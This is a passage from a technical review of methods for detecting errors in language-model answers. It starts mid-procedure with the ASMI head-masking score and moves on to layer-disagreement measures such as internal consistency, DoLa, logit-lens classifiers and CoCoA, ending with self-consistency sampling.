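3. Repeat this with new random selections of heads, until each token has 40 predictions.
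4. For each token, compute the mutual information among the 40 predictions, and reduce it if they favour tokens with similar meanings.
5. Average the results over the answer's tokens.

The masks apply to the heads' outputs, so every head in the chosen layer still attends to the same tokens as before. The layers below don't change either, and the method computes them only once.

Kim and colleagues chose a 15% removal rate and 40 passes to test every head without breaking the model. All four of their models have 32 heads per layer, so a pass removes about five on average. The chance that a particular head stays on in all 40 passes is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.0015, so the chance that at least one of the 32 goes untested is below 5%. A higher rate would need fewer passes but would more often remove over a quarter of the layer's heads, and the predictions might then change simply because the model no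 longer works properly.

Forty passes aren't enough to test combinations of heads. About 40% of pairs are never switched off together, so the score can underestimate how much a prediction depends on two heads that can replace each other.

Suppose a story says where several people are, and the question is where John is. With one set of heads missing, the model gives "bedroom" 90% and "garden" 10%. With another set missing, it gives them 30% and 70%. The average prediction is 60% and 40%, which has an entropy of 0.673. The two separate predictions have entropies of 0.325 and 0.611, with a mean of 0.468. The mutual information is the difference:

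0.673 − 0.468 = 0.205

The next step lowers the measured disagreement when the predictions agree in meaning. The agreement score is the expected similarity of two tokens, one drawn from each prediction. Identical tokens count as 1, and different tokens count as the cosine similarity of their output directions, or 0 if that is negative. Here the chance of drawing the same token twice is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, which leaves a 0.66 chance of drawing different tokens. The table uses invented similarities to compare this case with one in which the predictions differ only in the form of a word.

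| | "bedroom" or "garden" | "sleep" or "sleeping" |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Similarity of the two tokens | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Agreement | 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.406 | 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.868 |
| Token's score: mutual information × (1 − agreement) | 0.122 | 0.027 |

The discount removes differences in wording, but it also varies with the model's confidence. If two nearly identical predictions each split evenly between two unrelated tokens, their agreement is about 0.5. If both give the same token 90%, it is about 0.82. The discount is therefore smaller when the model was unsure anyway, so the measure of fragility also picks up some ordinary uncertainty.

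Kim and colleagues call the discounted score Sem-ASMI and the undiscounted one ASMI. A third version, Adapt-ASMI, also samples ten answers to the question. It applies the discount if the answers are near-paraphrases and phases it out as they diverge, because the disagreement is then more likely to be real.

### How well it ranks errors

The experiments used four small base models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Kim and colleagues avoided instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning changes what individual heads do. Three of the four datasets supply a text with each question: CoQA (stories), SQuAD (factual passages) and BabiQA (artificial scenes in which people move between rooms). The fourth, TriviaQA, was the closed-book control.

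They compared ASMI with 17 other scores. The table shows the PRR of the best ASMI version minus the PRR of the best competing score in each setting. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.056* | −0.053* | +0.030 | −0.060* |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.029* | −0.098* | +0.037* | −0.037* |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.008 | −0.047* | −0.295* | −0.049* |
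| Mistral-7B | +0.002 | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.012 |

ASMI ties or leads in eight of the twelve grounded settings, but only three of the leads are significant. It is significantly behind in the other four. The test is demanding because it compares ASMI with the best of 17 rivals in each setting, and no single rival did this well in all of them. But the best ASMI version was usually Adapt-ASMI, which requires ten extra answers.

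On SQuAD, ASMI trails on three of the four models. This is a problem for the theory, because SQuAD is a grounded dataset and fragility should be informative there. One possible reason is that SQuAD answers are longer, with a median of 18 tokens compared with three or four on the other datasets. If one fragile token makes an answer wrong, averaging over 18 tokens dilutes its effect on the score. In one set of runs on Qwen3-4B, using the most fragile token instead of the average did make the score's extra information about errors easier to detect.

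The choice of layer can also matter a lot. On BabiQA with Qwen3-8B, plain ASMI had a PRR of 0.78 when the masked layer was 70% of the way through the model, 0.48 at 80% and 0.76 at 90%. Kim and colleagues chose 60% because it worked best across these same datasets. When they repeated the choice on random halves of the data, they picked 60% again more than 99% of the time, so the choice didn't depend on particular questions. But they didn't test it on any other datasets.

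### Confident but fragile answers

ASMI is most useful for finding errors among answers the model is confident in. Kim and colleagues divided Qwen3-4B's answers into confident and unconfident halves by sequence probability, the probability the model gave to the whole answer, and into fragile and robust halves by Sem-ASMI. On BabiQA, 31% of the confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the confident and robust ones.

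They then used fragility as a second filter. They kept the confident half of the answers and discarded the more fragile half of those, leaving a quarter of the original answers. For comparison, they repeated the second step with token entropy instead of fragility. The table shows the share of the remaining answers that were wrong.

| | Confident half | After discarding by fragility | After discarding by entropy |
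|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

On both grounded datasets, BabiQA and CoQA, the fragility filter cuts the error by about half or more and clearly beats the entropy filter. Each dataset had about 1,000 answers in this analysis, so the final quarter is about 250 answers. On BabiQA, 14 of these were wrong with the fragility filter and 23 with the entropy filter. On CoQA, the counts were 18 and 27. An advantage of nine answers in each dataset is encouraging, but with so few errors its exact size is uncertain. SQuAD showed no gain among the same model's confident answers.

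The benefit disappears if a system has to answer most questions. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict errors from sequence probability and token entropy, then added Sem-ASMI as a third input. Adding it made no measurable difference when each classifier discarded only the 10%, 20% or 30% of answers it rated most likely to be wrong. They argue that Sem-ASMI's extra information concerns the confident answers, and that fitting a single rule to all answers averages it out. The score may therefore suit a system that can withhold all but its safest answers, but not one that has to catch only the few worst.

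### How much does it add to token entropy?

Fragile predictions are often uncertain too. On CoQA, the rank correlation between mutual information and token entropy was about 0.9 for single tokens. ASMI might therefore use a lot of computation to measure uncertainty that is already visible in the output.

To test this, Kim and colleagues removed the part of each answer's Sem-ASMI score that could be predicted from the answer's sequence probability and token entropy. They then measured how well the remainder, or residual, ranked wrong answers above right ones. The table gives the residual's AUROC.

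| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| CoQA | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| SQuAD | 0.550 and 0.501 | 0.543 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 0.495 | 0.511 |

They report that the residual beats chance in five of the six grounded cases, all but CoQA on Qwen3-8B, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. One of the five, SQuAD on Qwen3-4B, is doubtful because the residual did no better than chance in a second run that differed only in its random masks. The other four cases are fairly clear, but the extra information is weak. Adding Sem-ASMI to the two output measures raised AUROC by at most 0.020.

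The evidence for disagreement alone, without the discount for meaning, is less consistent. Plain ASMI had a higher PRR than mean token entropy in seven of the twelve grounded settings and a lower one in five. Kim and colleagues also compared plain ASMI with the entropy of the average of the 40 masked predictions, which ranked answers almost exactly as ordinary token entropy does. With Qwen3-4B, plain ASMI was not significantly better than this entropy on BabiQA or CoQA, but Sem-ASMI was, by 0.046 PRR on BabiQA and 0.093 on CoQA.

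Much of Sem-ASMI's success therefore depends on the discount. Kim and colleagues say the discount helps because it removes harmless differences in wording, such as between "sleep" and "sleeping". But it also brings ordinary uncertainty into the score, which could also have helped. Counting only identical tokens as similar would separate the two effects, because it would keep the extra uncertainty but no longer discount related words. Some direct evidence for disagreement itself comes from BabiQA with Qwen3-8B, where the residual of plain ASMI had an AUROC of 0.687, higher than Sem-ASMI's 0.603.

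### Closed-book questions

On TriviaQA, the best ASMI version was significantly worse than the best rival for three of the four models. Sem-ASMI still ranked errors much better than chance on Qwen3-4B, with a PRR of 0.66 compared with zero for random discarding, but sequence probability reached 0.72 with no extra computation. In the residual test, ASMI added nothing useful after accounting for sequence probability and token entropy.

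TriviaQA differs from the grounded datasets in other ways, so the missing text might not be the reason. For a closer comparison, Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same 5,000 SQuAD questions with and without their passages. With the passage, Sem-ASMI's PRR was 0.034 below that of sequence probability, which could have been chance. Without it, the gap was 0.054 and statistically significant.

They interpret this as the same boundary appearing within one dataset, but the evidence is weak. The gap grew by only 0.020, and the 95% intervals, −0.078 to +0.010 and −0.088 to −0.021, overlap for most of their length. Only one of the gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ. The conditions also differ in difficulty, because removing the passage made nearly every answer wrong and lowered average answer quality from 0.867 to 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1. The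 contrast between TriviaQA and the other datasets is still better evidence for the boundary.

To save computation, ASMI normally keeps the 64 most probable tokens from each masked prediction and lumps the rest together. This discards more detail on trivia questions, which have many plausible answers. But the lost detail does not explain why Sem-ASMI did worse than sequence probability, because it remained significantly behind when the limit was raised to 256 tokens.

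Although masking heads failed on closed-book questions, a model's internal values may still contain information about them, and masking may be the wrong way to find it. In experiments that included trivia questions, Liang and colleagues found that probes given the residual stream had their largest advantage over probes given output probabilities on confident errors.

### A model that masking barely moves

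The worst of the grounded results, a deficit of 0.295 PRR for Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, occurred because switching heads off hardly changed the model's predictions. The average mutual information was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, compared with 0.017 for right answers and 0.045 for wrong ones in Qwen3-8B.

Llama-2-7B still got many of these questions wrong, so robustness alone is not evidence that an answer is right. A model can rely on a bad shortcut that many heads support, such as copying whichever location the text mentioned last. On these answers, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.75 and plain ASMI had 0.60, so the output was a better signal of error than the heads were.

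Users could at least treat very low mutual information across a whole dataset as a reason not to rely on the score, and they can measure it without labelled answers. Kim and colleagues suggest this, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the failure and have only one example.

### Which heads make a prediction fragile?

Mutual information measures how much the predictions vary but does not identify the heads responsible. To find them, Kim and colleagues ran 300 masked passes on Qwen3-4B and, for each head, compared the passes with it off to those with it on. If a token's predictions lie 0.30 from their average when a head is off and 0.05 when it is on, that head's importance for the token is 0.25. On fragile tokens, importance was spread over the equivalent of about ten heads.

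They then took the 200 most fragile tokens in each dataset and switched off the most important heads for each token. The table shows how often this changed the model's top choice.

| Heads switched off | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 8 | 43% | 25% | 42% | 63% |

The same procedure changed at most 1% of the 200 least fragile tokens. Some of that contrast arises because the researchers had selected the tokens by how strongly they reacted to masking. But the experiment shows that a few heads can determine the prediction, including on closed-book questions, where predictions changed most often.

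Answers recalled from memory can therefore be fragile too, as well as answers taken from a text. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads also have to extract a memorised fact from the feed-forward blocks' output, and that this step can be fragile whether or not the fact is correct. If so, many correct answers to closed-book questions will look fragile, which would explain why the score adds nothing on those questions.

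They also report that, as fragility increased, importance was concentrated in fewer heads on the grounded datasets but spread over more heads on TriviaQA. These correlations are small, from 0.09 to 0.14 on the grounded datasets and −0.10 on TriviaQA, and they relate concentration to mutual information rather than to errors. The claim that fragility is linked to errors only on grounded questions therefore rests on the residual test, not on the analysis of heads.

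None of these tests shows whether the heads were in conflict. In one BabiQA error, the model confidently answered "bedroom" when the right answer was "garden". Most predictions made with heads switched off repeated the mistake, but a minority changed to "garden". We would expect this if some heads were supporting the right answer and others were outweighing them. But a prediction can also be fragile because one head supports it and no other head contributes. Direct logit attribution on the same tokens could distinguish the two cases by showing whether the remaining heads pushed towards "garden" before anything was switched off.

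### Is the attention in RAUQ doing any work?

ASMI's closest rival among the attention-based scores is RAUQ, which combines one head's attention to the preceding token with a measure of the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues tested two versions, one measuring confidence with token probability and the other with token entropy. On CoQA, the entropy version's PRR was 0.03 to 0.10 higher on all four models. They conclude that RAUQ performs well because of its entropy term, not attention.

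This comparison can't establish that, because both versions use attention in the same way. It shows only that attention worked better with entropy than with probability. The original RAUQ study, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, tests the contribution of attention more directly by removing the attention weights. On CoQA, PRR was 0.267 without the weights and 0.265 with them, so Kim and colleagues appear to be right about that dataset. But on WMT19, a translation dataset, removing the weights lowered PRR from 0.509 to 0.313, so attention does contribute to RAUQ on some tasks.

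### What it costs

With Qwen3-4B, writing and scoring a CoQA answer took 6.35 seconds with Sem-ASMI, compared with 4.14 seconds using only sequence probability. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, took 8.73 seconds. On SQuAD, which has shorter texts, Sem-ASMI took 2.48 seconds, more than three times as long as sequence probability (0.75 seconds) and also longer than semantic entropy (2.16 seconds). Adapt-ASMI was the slowest on both datasets, at 10.77 seconds on CoQA and 3.76 on SQuAD. These are medians over 200 questions on one type of hardware.

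Sem-ASMI needs about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary scoring pass, but it can run the 40 masked versions in parallel, whereas a model has to write a new answer one token at a time. RAUQ needs much less computation because it reads attention weights that the model has already computed, and it added only 0.3% to the running time in its own study.

Sem-ASMI's results also change little from run to run. On a fixed set of 500 CoQA answers, drawing new random masks changed its PRR by about 0.004, while drawing new samples changed semantic entropy's PRR by about 0.020.

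### Dropout and random noise

Switching off parts of a network to measure uncertainty is older than ASMI. Dropout is a training technique that disables random units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes how Gal and Ghahramani left dropout on after training and ran the network several times. Under certain assumptions, the runs approximate predictions from a range of models that all fit the training data, so disagreement among the runs indicates what the network hasn't learned.

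*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the same formula as ASMI to ordinary dropout. It runs a model 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.1 and computes the mutual information at each token. The main difference is that ordinary dropout disables individual units throughout the network, while ASMI disables whole heads in one layer. Ordinary dropout therefore can't show whether a prediction depends on attention in particular.

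Kim and colleagues note that the theory behind dropout doesn't directly apply to modern language models, which developers often train without it. Dropout can still make predictions vary. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) forced a dropout rate of 0.1 on two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, and found non-zero mutual information on all 500 test sequences. But this variation doesn't necessarily measure what a model doesn't know. In *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), networks with dropout could remain confident about inputs far from their training data, where their uncertainty should have risen. Kim and colleagues treat ASMI only as a measure of disagreement, citing formal objections to using entropy to separate a model's ignorance from other uncertainty.

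*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds small random changes to the query and key matrices in every attention layer. This changes where the heads attend, whereas ASMI removes the heads' outputs without changing their attention. TokUR adds up two scores over the whole answer, the average entropy of the separate predictions and the disagreement between them.

TokUR was tested mainly on mathematics problems, where disagreement detected wrong solutions about as well as average entropy did. With Llama-3.1-8B, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.829 on MATH500 and 0.783 on the easier GSM8K, compared with 0.824 and 0.810 for average entropy. Both scores beat an ordinary entropy baseline by a wide margin on MATH500, but since average entropy does just as well there, disagreement can't be the main reason. TokUR adds scores over tokens instead of averaging them, so longer solutions tend to be rated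 more suspect, which may explain some of the advantage.

Disagreement did worse on FactScore, which checks the individual facts in a model's writing. Overall, 52.4% of the facts from Qwen2.5-3B were correct. Keeping the half with the lowest average entropy raised this to 61.5%, but keeping the half with the least disagreement lowered it to 45.3%. The model writes these texts from memory, so the result fits the boundary that Kim and colleagues propose. However, one small model on one dataset is weak evidence.

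Nobody has yet shown that attention heads are the right part of the model to disturb. Kim and colleagues state that their theory would be wrong if equally strong disturbances to other components in the same layer worked as well, but they report no such test. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds random noise to the feed-forward blocks instead and measures how much the sampled answers vary. A direct comparison would apply both kinds of disturbance to the same answers, adjusted so that they change the predictions by the same amount on average. If feed-forward noise predicted grounded errors equally well, ASMI would be measuring general instability rather than dependence on particular heads.

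## Does disagreement between layers predict errors?

Researchers can also look for disagreement between a model's layers, which requires no masking or noise. Each layer outputs an updated residual stream, which the logit lens converts into a prediction. Researchers can then compare the predictions directly, for example when layer 20's top prediction is Canberra and the final layer's is Sydney.

### Reading a prediction from each layer

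As *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) explains, the logit lens applies the model's usual output step to the state after each layer. At the last layer, this reproduces the model's real output. At an earlier layer, it shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

But the remaining layers do add something, and the logit lens can misread early layers for the same reason that direct attribution can. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two older models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read. They also compared each layer's average prediction over many texts with the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, Pythia-160M differs from Pythia-12B, a model 75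 times larger, by only 0.0068 bits.

Their tuned lens removes much of this bias by learning a linear map for each layer that brings the layer's predictions as close as possible to the final ones. Disagreement that remains under the tuned lens is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the reading method.

Early layers' predictions would usually differ from the last layer's even with a perfect lens, because the computation is unfinished. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). At the first layer, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the final layer. The model later replaced about 80% of those early guesses. A common word is a sensible guess when the state contains little information from the rest of the sentence.

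The number of layers a model needs also depends on the token. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of function words and punctuation settle in early layers, while predictions of nouns and verbs settle in later ones. When models labelled reviews as positive or negative, the intermediate layers favoured "positive" on average until the end of the network. A raw count of disagreeing layers would therefore make a correct "negative" look more doubtful than a correct "positive".

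### Internal consistency

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, were the first to turn agreement between layers into a score for reasoning. They asked true-or-false questions, let the model write out its reasoning, and applied the logit lens at the token where it gives its answer. The score is

internal consistency = earlier layers that match the final prediction / all earlier layers

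Suppose a model has nine layers and answers "True" to two questions.

| | Predictions of layers 1 to 8 | Final layer | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | F, T, F, T, T, T, T, T | T | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Question 2 | F, T, F, F, T, F, F, F | T | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The second answer is more suspect because most layers favoured "False" and only the last one reversed it. The score ignores each layer's confidence and weights early and late layers equally.

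Comparing a layer's answer with the model's final answer also requires a correction for layers biased towards one answer. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% for every question. That layer would agree with every final "True" and disagree with every final "False", so its agreement would depend on which answer the model gave, not on whether the answer was right. Xie and colleagues therefore balance each layer's predictions between the two answers. One way is to count a layer as predicting "True" only when its probability is above that layer's median. If the median is 95%, a probability of 92% counts as "False". This works on their datasets, which contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but someone asking a single question has no median to use.

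Researchers tested four models on reading comprehension (BoolQ), tracking coin flips (CoinFlip) and two sets of logic puzzles (PrOntoQA and ProofWriter). Reasoning that led to a wrong answer typically had lower internal consistency. However, asking models to write out their reasoning lowered consistency while raising average accuracy, so consistency scores from different kinds of prompt aren't comparable.

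They then used the score to improve accuracy. The model answered each question 40 times, and they weighted each answer's vote by its internal consistency. They also tried weighting votes by the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, which requires only the final layer. The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets, in per cent.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8×7B |
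|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 60.6 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| Plain vote of 40 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| Weighted by probability gap | 62.2 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Weighted by internal consistency | 62.4 | 70.6 | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| Same, with learned layer weights | 63.8 | 71.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 |

Xie and colleagues report gains of 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single answer, which include the benefit of voting. Internal consistency beat a plain vote by 0.6 to 1.7 points and the probability gap by only 0.2 to 1.2. When the prompt instead broke each problem into simpler questions, the probability gap did slightly better than internal consistency on three of the four models.

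Learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 labelled examples helped more. Weights learned on PrOntoQA worked about as well on the other three datasets as weights learned on those datasets. This suggests that agreement is more informative in some layers than in others, and that similar layers are useful across these tasks.

### When late layers change the answer

Internal consistency treats a late change of prediction as a sign that the answer may be wrong, whereas an earlier method, DoLa, relies on late changes being improvements. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) noticed that when LLaMA-7B correctly answered a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" had settled by the middle layers. They inferred that the upper layers were adding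 facts.

DoLa finds the earlier layer that differs most from the final one and scores each plausible token by

ln(final probability / earlier probability)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. If Seattle's probability stays at 50% between an earlier layer and the final layer while Olympia's rises from 10% to 40%, Seattle scores 0 and Olympia scores 1.39. DoLa therefore picks Olympia, although the final layer gave Seattle the higher probability. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA.

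Late layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks in which every worked example was mislabelled. In GPT-J, accuracy was about the same as with correct examples up to layer 13 or 14, but lower in later layers. Removing every layer after the 16th raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%.

Attention heads caused most of this damage. Switching off only the late heads in GPT-J gave 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks gave 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the problem to heads that copy wrong labels from the examples. Removing five of them closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and mislabelled examples, averaged over 14 datasets. The disagreement between layers was thus partly the effect of a few heads. (In GPT-NeoX-20B, removing the late layers made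 little difference.)

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with 16 layers. With misleading labels in the prompt, logit-lens accuracy was nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11 but fell to 0% by layer 14. In the control condition, it fell from nearly 100% to 49%, so some of the apparent loss doesn't depend on the misleading labels.

In other tasks, the late reversal makes the answer right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* examines a 28-layer model told not to use a particular word. The forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it failed.

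The most direct evidence that late revision can be a good sign comes from models that write long chains of reasoning. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, counted the tokens for which the model's prediction came close to its final prediction only in about the last 15% of layers. They sampled 25 responses to each question in four hard mathematics and science benchmarks, and sorted the responses into five groups by their share of these late-settling tokens. Accuracy tended to be higher in groups with a larger share. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

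A correlation over five group averages can be high even if the measure predicts individual answers poorly. Filler may also explain part of the correlation. Routine words settle early, so a rambling response has a lower share of late-settling tokens, and longer responses were usually less accurate in these tests. Still, the result contradicts the simple rule that late revision means error.

Chen and colleagues' finding doesn't directly contradict the one on internal consistency, because they measured every token of the response, while Xie and colleagues measured only the final answer. A model may need many layers to work out a hard step, but only a few to settle on the answer that step implies once it has written the step down.

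### Training classifiers on the layers

A trained classifier can learn which late changes in a model's prediction are signs of error. Liu, Jain and colleagues (*LLM Microscope*, 2025) tested this on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the entropy of the prediction, along with the rank and probability of the token the model eventually wrote. A low probability for that token at an earlier layer is a form of disagreement with the output.

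Classifiers trained on all the layers had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Liu and colleagues then trained one classifier on the final layer alone and another on all the earlier layers. The classifier trained on the earlier layers had the higher AUROC for every model, which is good evidence that those layers contain information about errors that the final prediction lacks.

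It is less clear how much of that information reflects disagreement between layers. The earlier layers provide many times more measurements than the final one, and they include the second-to-last layer, whose prediction is usually close to the output. The most important features in the combined TriviaQA classifiers were the entropy and token probability at the final layer. Classifiers trained on a single early layer did about as well as those trained on a single late layer, which a conflict that develops late in the model wouldn't explain. The early layers may instead indicate that a question is unfamiliar.

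Correcting the logit lens's biases made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the tuned lens, which makes this correction, gave an AUROC of 0.846 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.847 for the logit lens. A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn each layer's usual bias, as Wang and colleagues' detector could learn each head's baseline.

One of the features measures disagreement more directly, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens's predictions just before and just after each feed-forward block. Used alone, it had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The size of the divergence may indicate whether the model is recalling a familiar fact, which would help less on MMLU because the answer options are already in the prompt.

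*TriLens* (2026) applies the logit lens separately to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the whole state at each layer, and records the entropy of each. The separate readings can reveal a conflict that partly cancels out in the state. For hallucinated text, uncertainty more often rises again partway through the model instead of falling steadily. *TriLens* also reports that measuring only each layer's divergence from the final layer loses information. A layer evenly split between two answers may be as far from the final prediction as one confident in a wrong answer.

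Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, track how the model's hidden state moves. Within each group of neighbouring layers, they find the directions that separate the leading token from its closest rivals. They measure how far the state moves along those directions at each layer and how sharply it turns, then train a small network to recognise the patterns that accompany hallucination. The labels came from ChatGPT. The table gives AUROC on four tasks from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark.

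| | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| General requests | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Dialogue | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

AUROC is typically above 0.65 on question answering and general requests, which is useful but modest for a trained detector, and close to chance on dialogue. Jeong and colleagues found that errors in question answering often came with a burst of movement in a narrow band of layers. In summaries and dialogue, the movement was more often spread out and similar to the movement in correct text. The labels for these tasks may also be less reliable, since a summary can be wrong in one small detail. The main results include no comparison with token entropy, so it is unclear whether the movement provides any information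 beyond the output probabilities.

### Steering away from unstable text

A model can also use disagreement between layers while it is still writing. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, propose a method called CoCoA, which has the model draft several continuations wherever more than one next token is plausible. It measures how much the internal state changes direction from layer to layer in the middle third of the model, or how far those layers are from the final one. Both versions use the cosine distance between states, averaged over the tokens of the draft, so they don't need the logit lens. The main version then chooses the draft with the highest

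log-probability × (1 + α × instability)

Log-probabilities are negative, so instability lowers the score. With α set to 1, a draft with a log-probability of −2.0 and an instability of 0.5 scores −3.0. A slightly less likely draft, with a log-probability of −2.2 and an instability of 0.3, scores −2.86 and ranks higher.

On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, CoCoA raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37.8 to 50.2. When α was set to zero, CoCoA still chose among drafts but ignored instability, and the score was 42.2. About a third of the gain therefore came from comparing whole drafts and two thirds from the instability penalty. The penalty added less to truthfulness alone, which rose from 66.0% to 76.3% without it and to 80.0% with it.

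The choice of layers mattered. In a separate comparison, measuring instability over all layers gave a combined score of 42.8, barely above the 42.2 without any penalty, while measuring it over only the middle third gave 48.1. This fits the evidence that early layers change a lot whether or not the answer is right.

The benefit doesn't extend to all models. The best version gained 3.5 points on Mistral-7B and 2.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, but lost 2.5 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.3 on the 32-billion-parameter one. (DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on Mistral and all three Qwen models, so its early success with LLaMA hasn't carried over well either.) CoCoA's gains on other tasks were mostly small, such as 1.2 points on school mathematics.

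Subbalakshmi and colleagues also found that their scores differed clearly between supported and hallucinated answers, both on TruthfulQA and on a set of dialogue summaries. But these scores include the log-probability, so the result doesn't show that instability alone can detect errors.

### Layers compared with heads

Each layer adds its output to a state that already contains the output of every earlier layer, so agreement between layers 20 and 21 is weak evidence that either is right. Heads in the same layer read the same input and write their outputs separately, but heads in different layers aren't independent, because later heads can compensate for changes in earlier ones (self-repair).

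The two kinds of disagreement can occur separately. The table shows two invented models, each with three layers and two heads per layer, and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Positive numbers indicate support for Canberra over Sydney.

| | Conflict within layers | Conflict between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 heads | +3, −2 | −1, −1 |
| Layer 2 heads | +3, −2 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Layer 3 heads | +3, −2 | +2, +2 |
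| Canberra's lead after each layer | +1, +2, +3 | −2, −1, +3 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 0 |

Both models end with the same lead for Canberra. In the first, the heads in every layer oppose each other, but every layer predicts Canberra. In the second, the heads within each layer agree, but the prediction changes from Sydney to Canberra at the end. A detector that compares predictions across layers would miss the conflict in the first model, and one that compares heads within a layer would miss the conflict in the second.

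For text models, disagreement between layers has stronger evidence behind it as a predictor of errors than disagreement between heads. Researchers have tested it directly against right and wrong answers in several families of models. It predicted errors on closed-book trivia, where masking heads added no predictive information beyond the output probabilities. No comparable study shows that text models make more errors when their heads attend to different tokens or favour different answers.

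The best results for layers come from classifiers that are trained on labelled answers and use each layer's uncertainty as well as the agreement between layers. Internal consistency, which measures only agreement and needs no labelled answers, improved on a plain vote by less than two points. The experiments on layers and heads used different models and questions, so they don't show which signal predicts errors better.

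## How does it compare with sampling several answers or running several models?

Measuring disagreement between a model's heads or layers requires access to its internal values, while anyone can ask a model the same question several times, or ask several models, and check whether the answers match. These methods are simpler and better tested, so an internal signal is useful only if it takes less compute or catches errors they miss.

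### Taking a vote among samples

A language model can choose each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning many times and took the most common final answer. In one problem, the task is to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most probable token, it answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. The method relies on correct reasoning leading to the same answer more often than mistaken reasoning does.

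With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. (This self-consistency compares complete answers, whereas the internal consistency score compares layers within one answer.)

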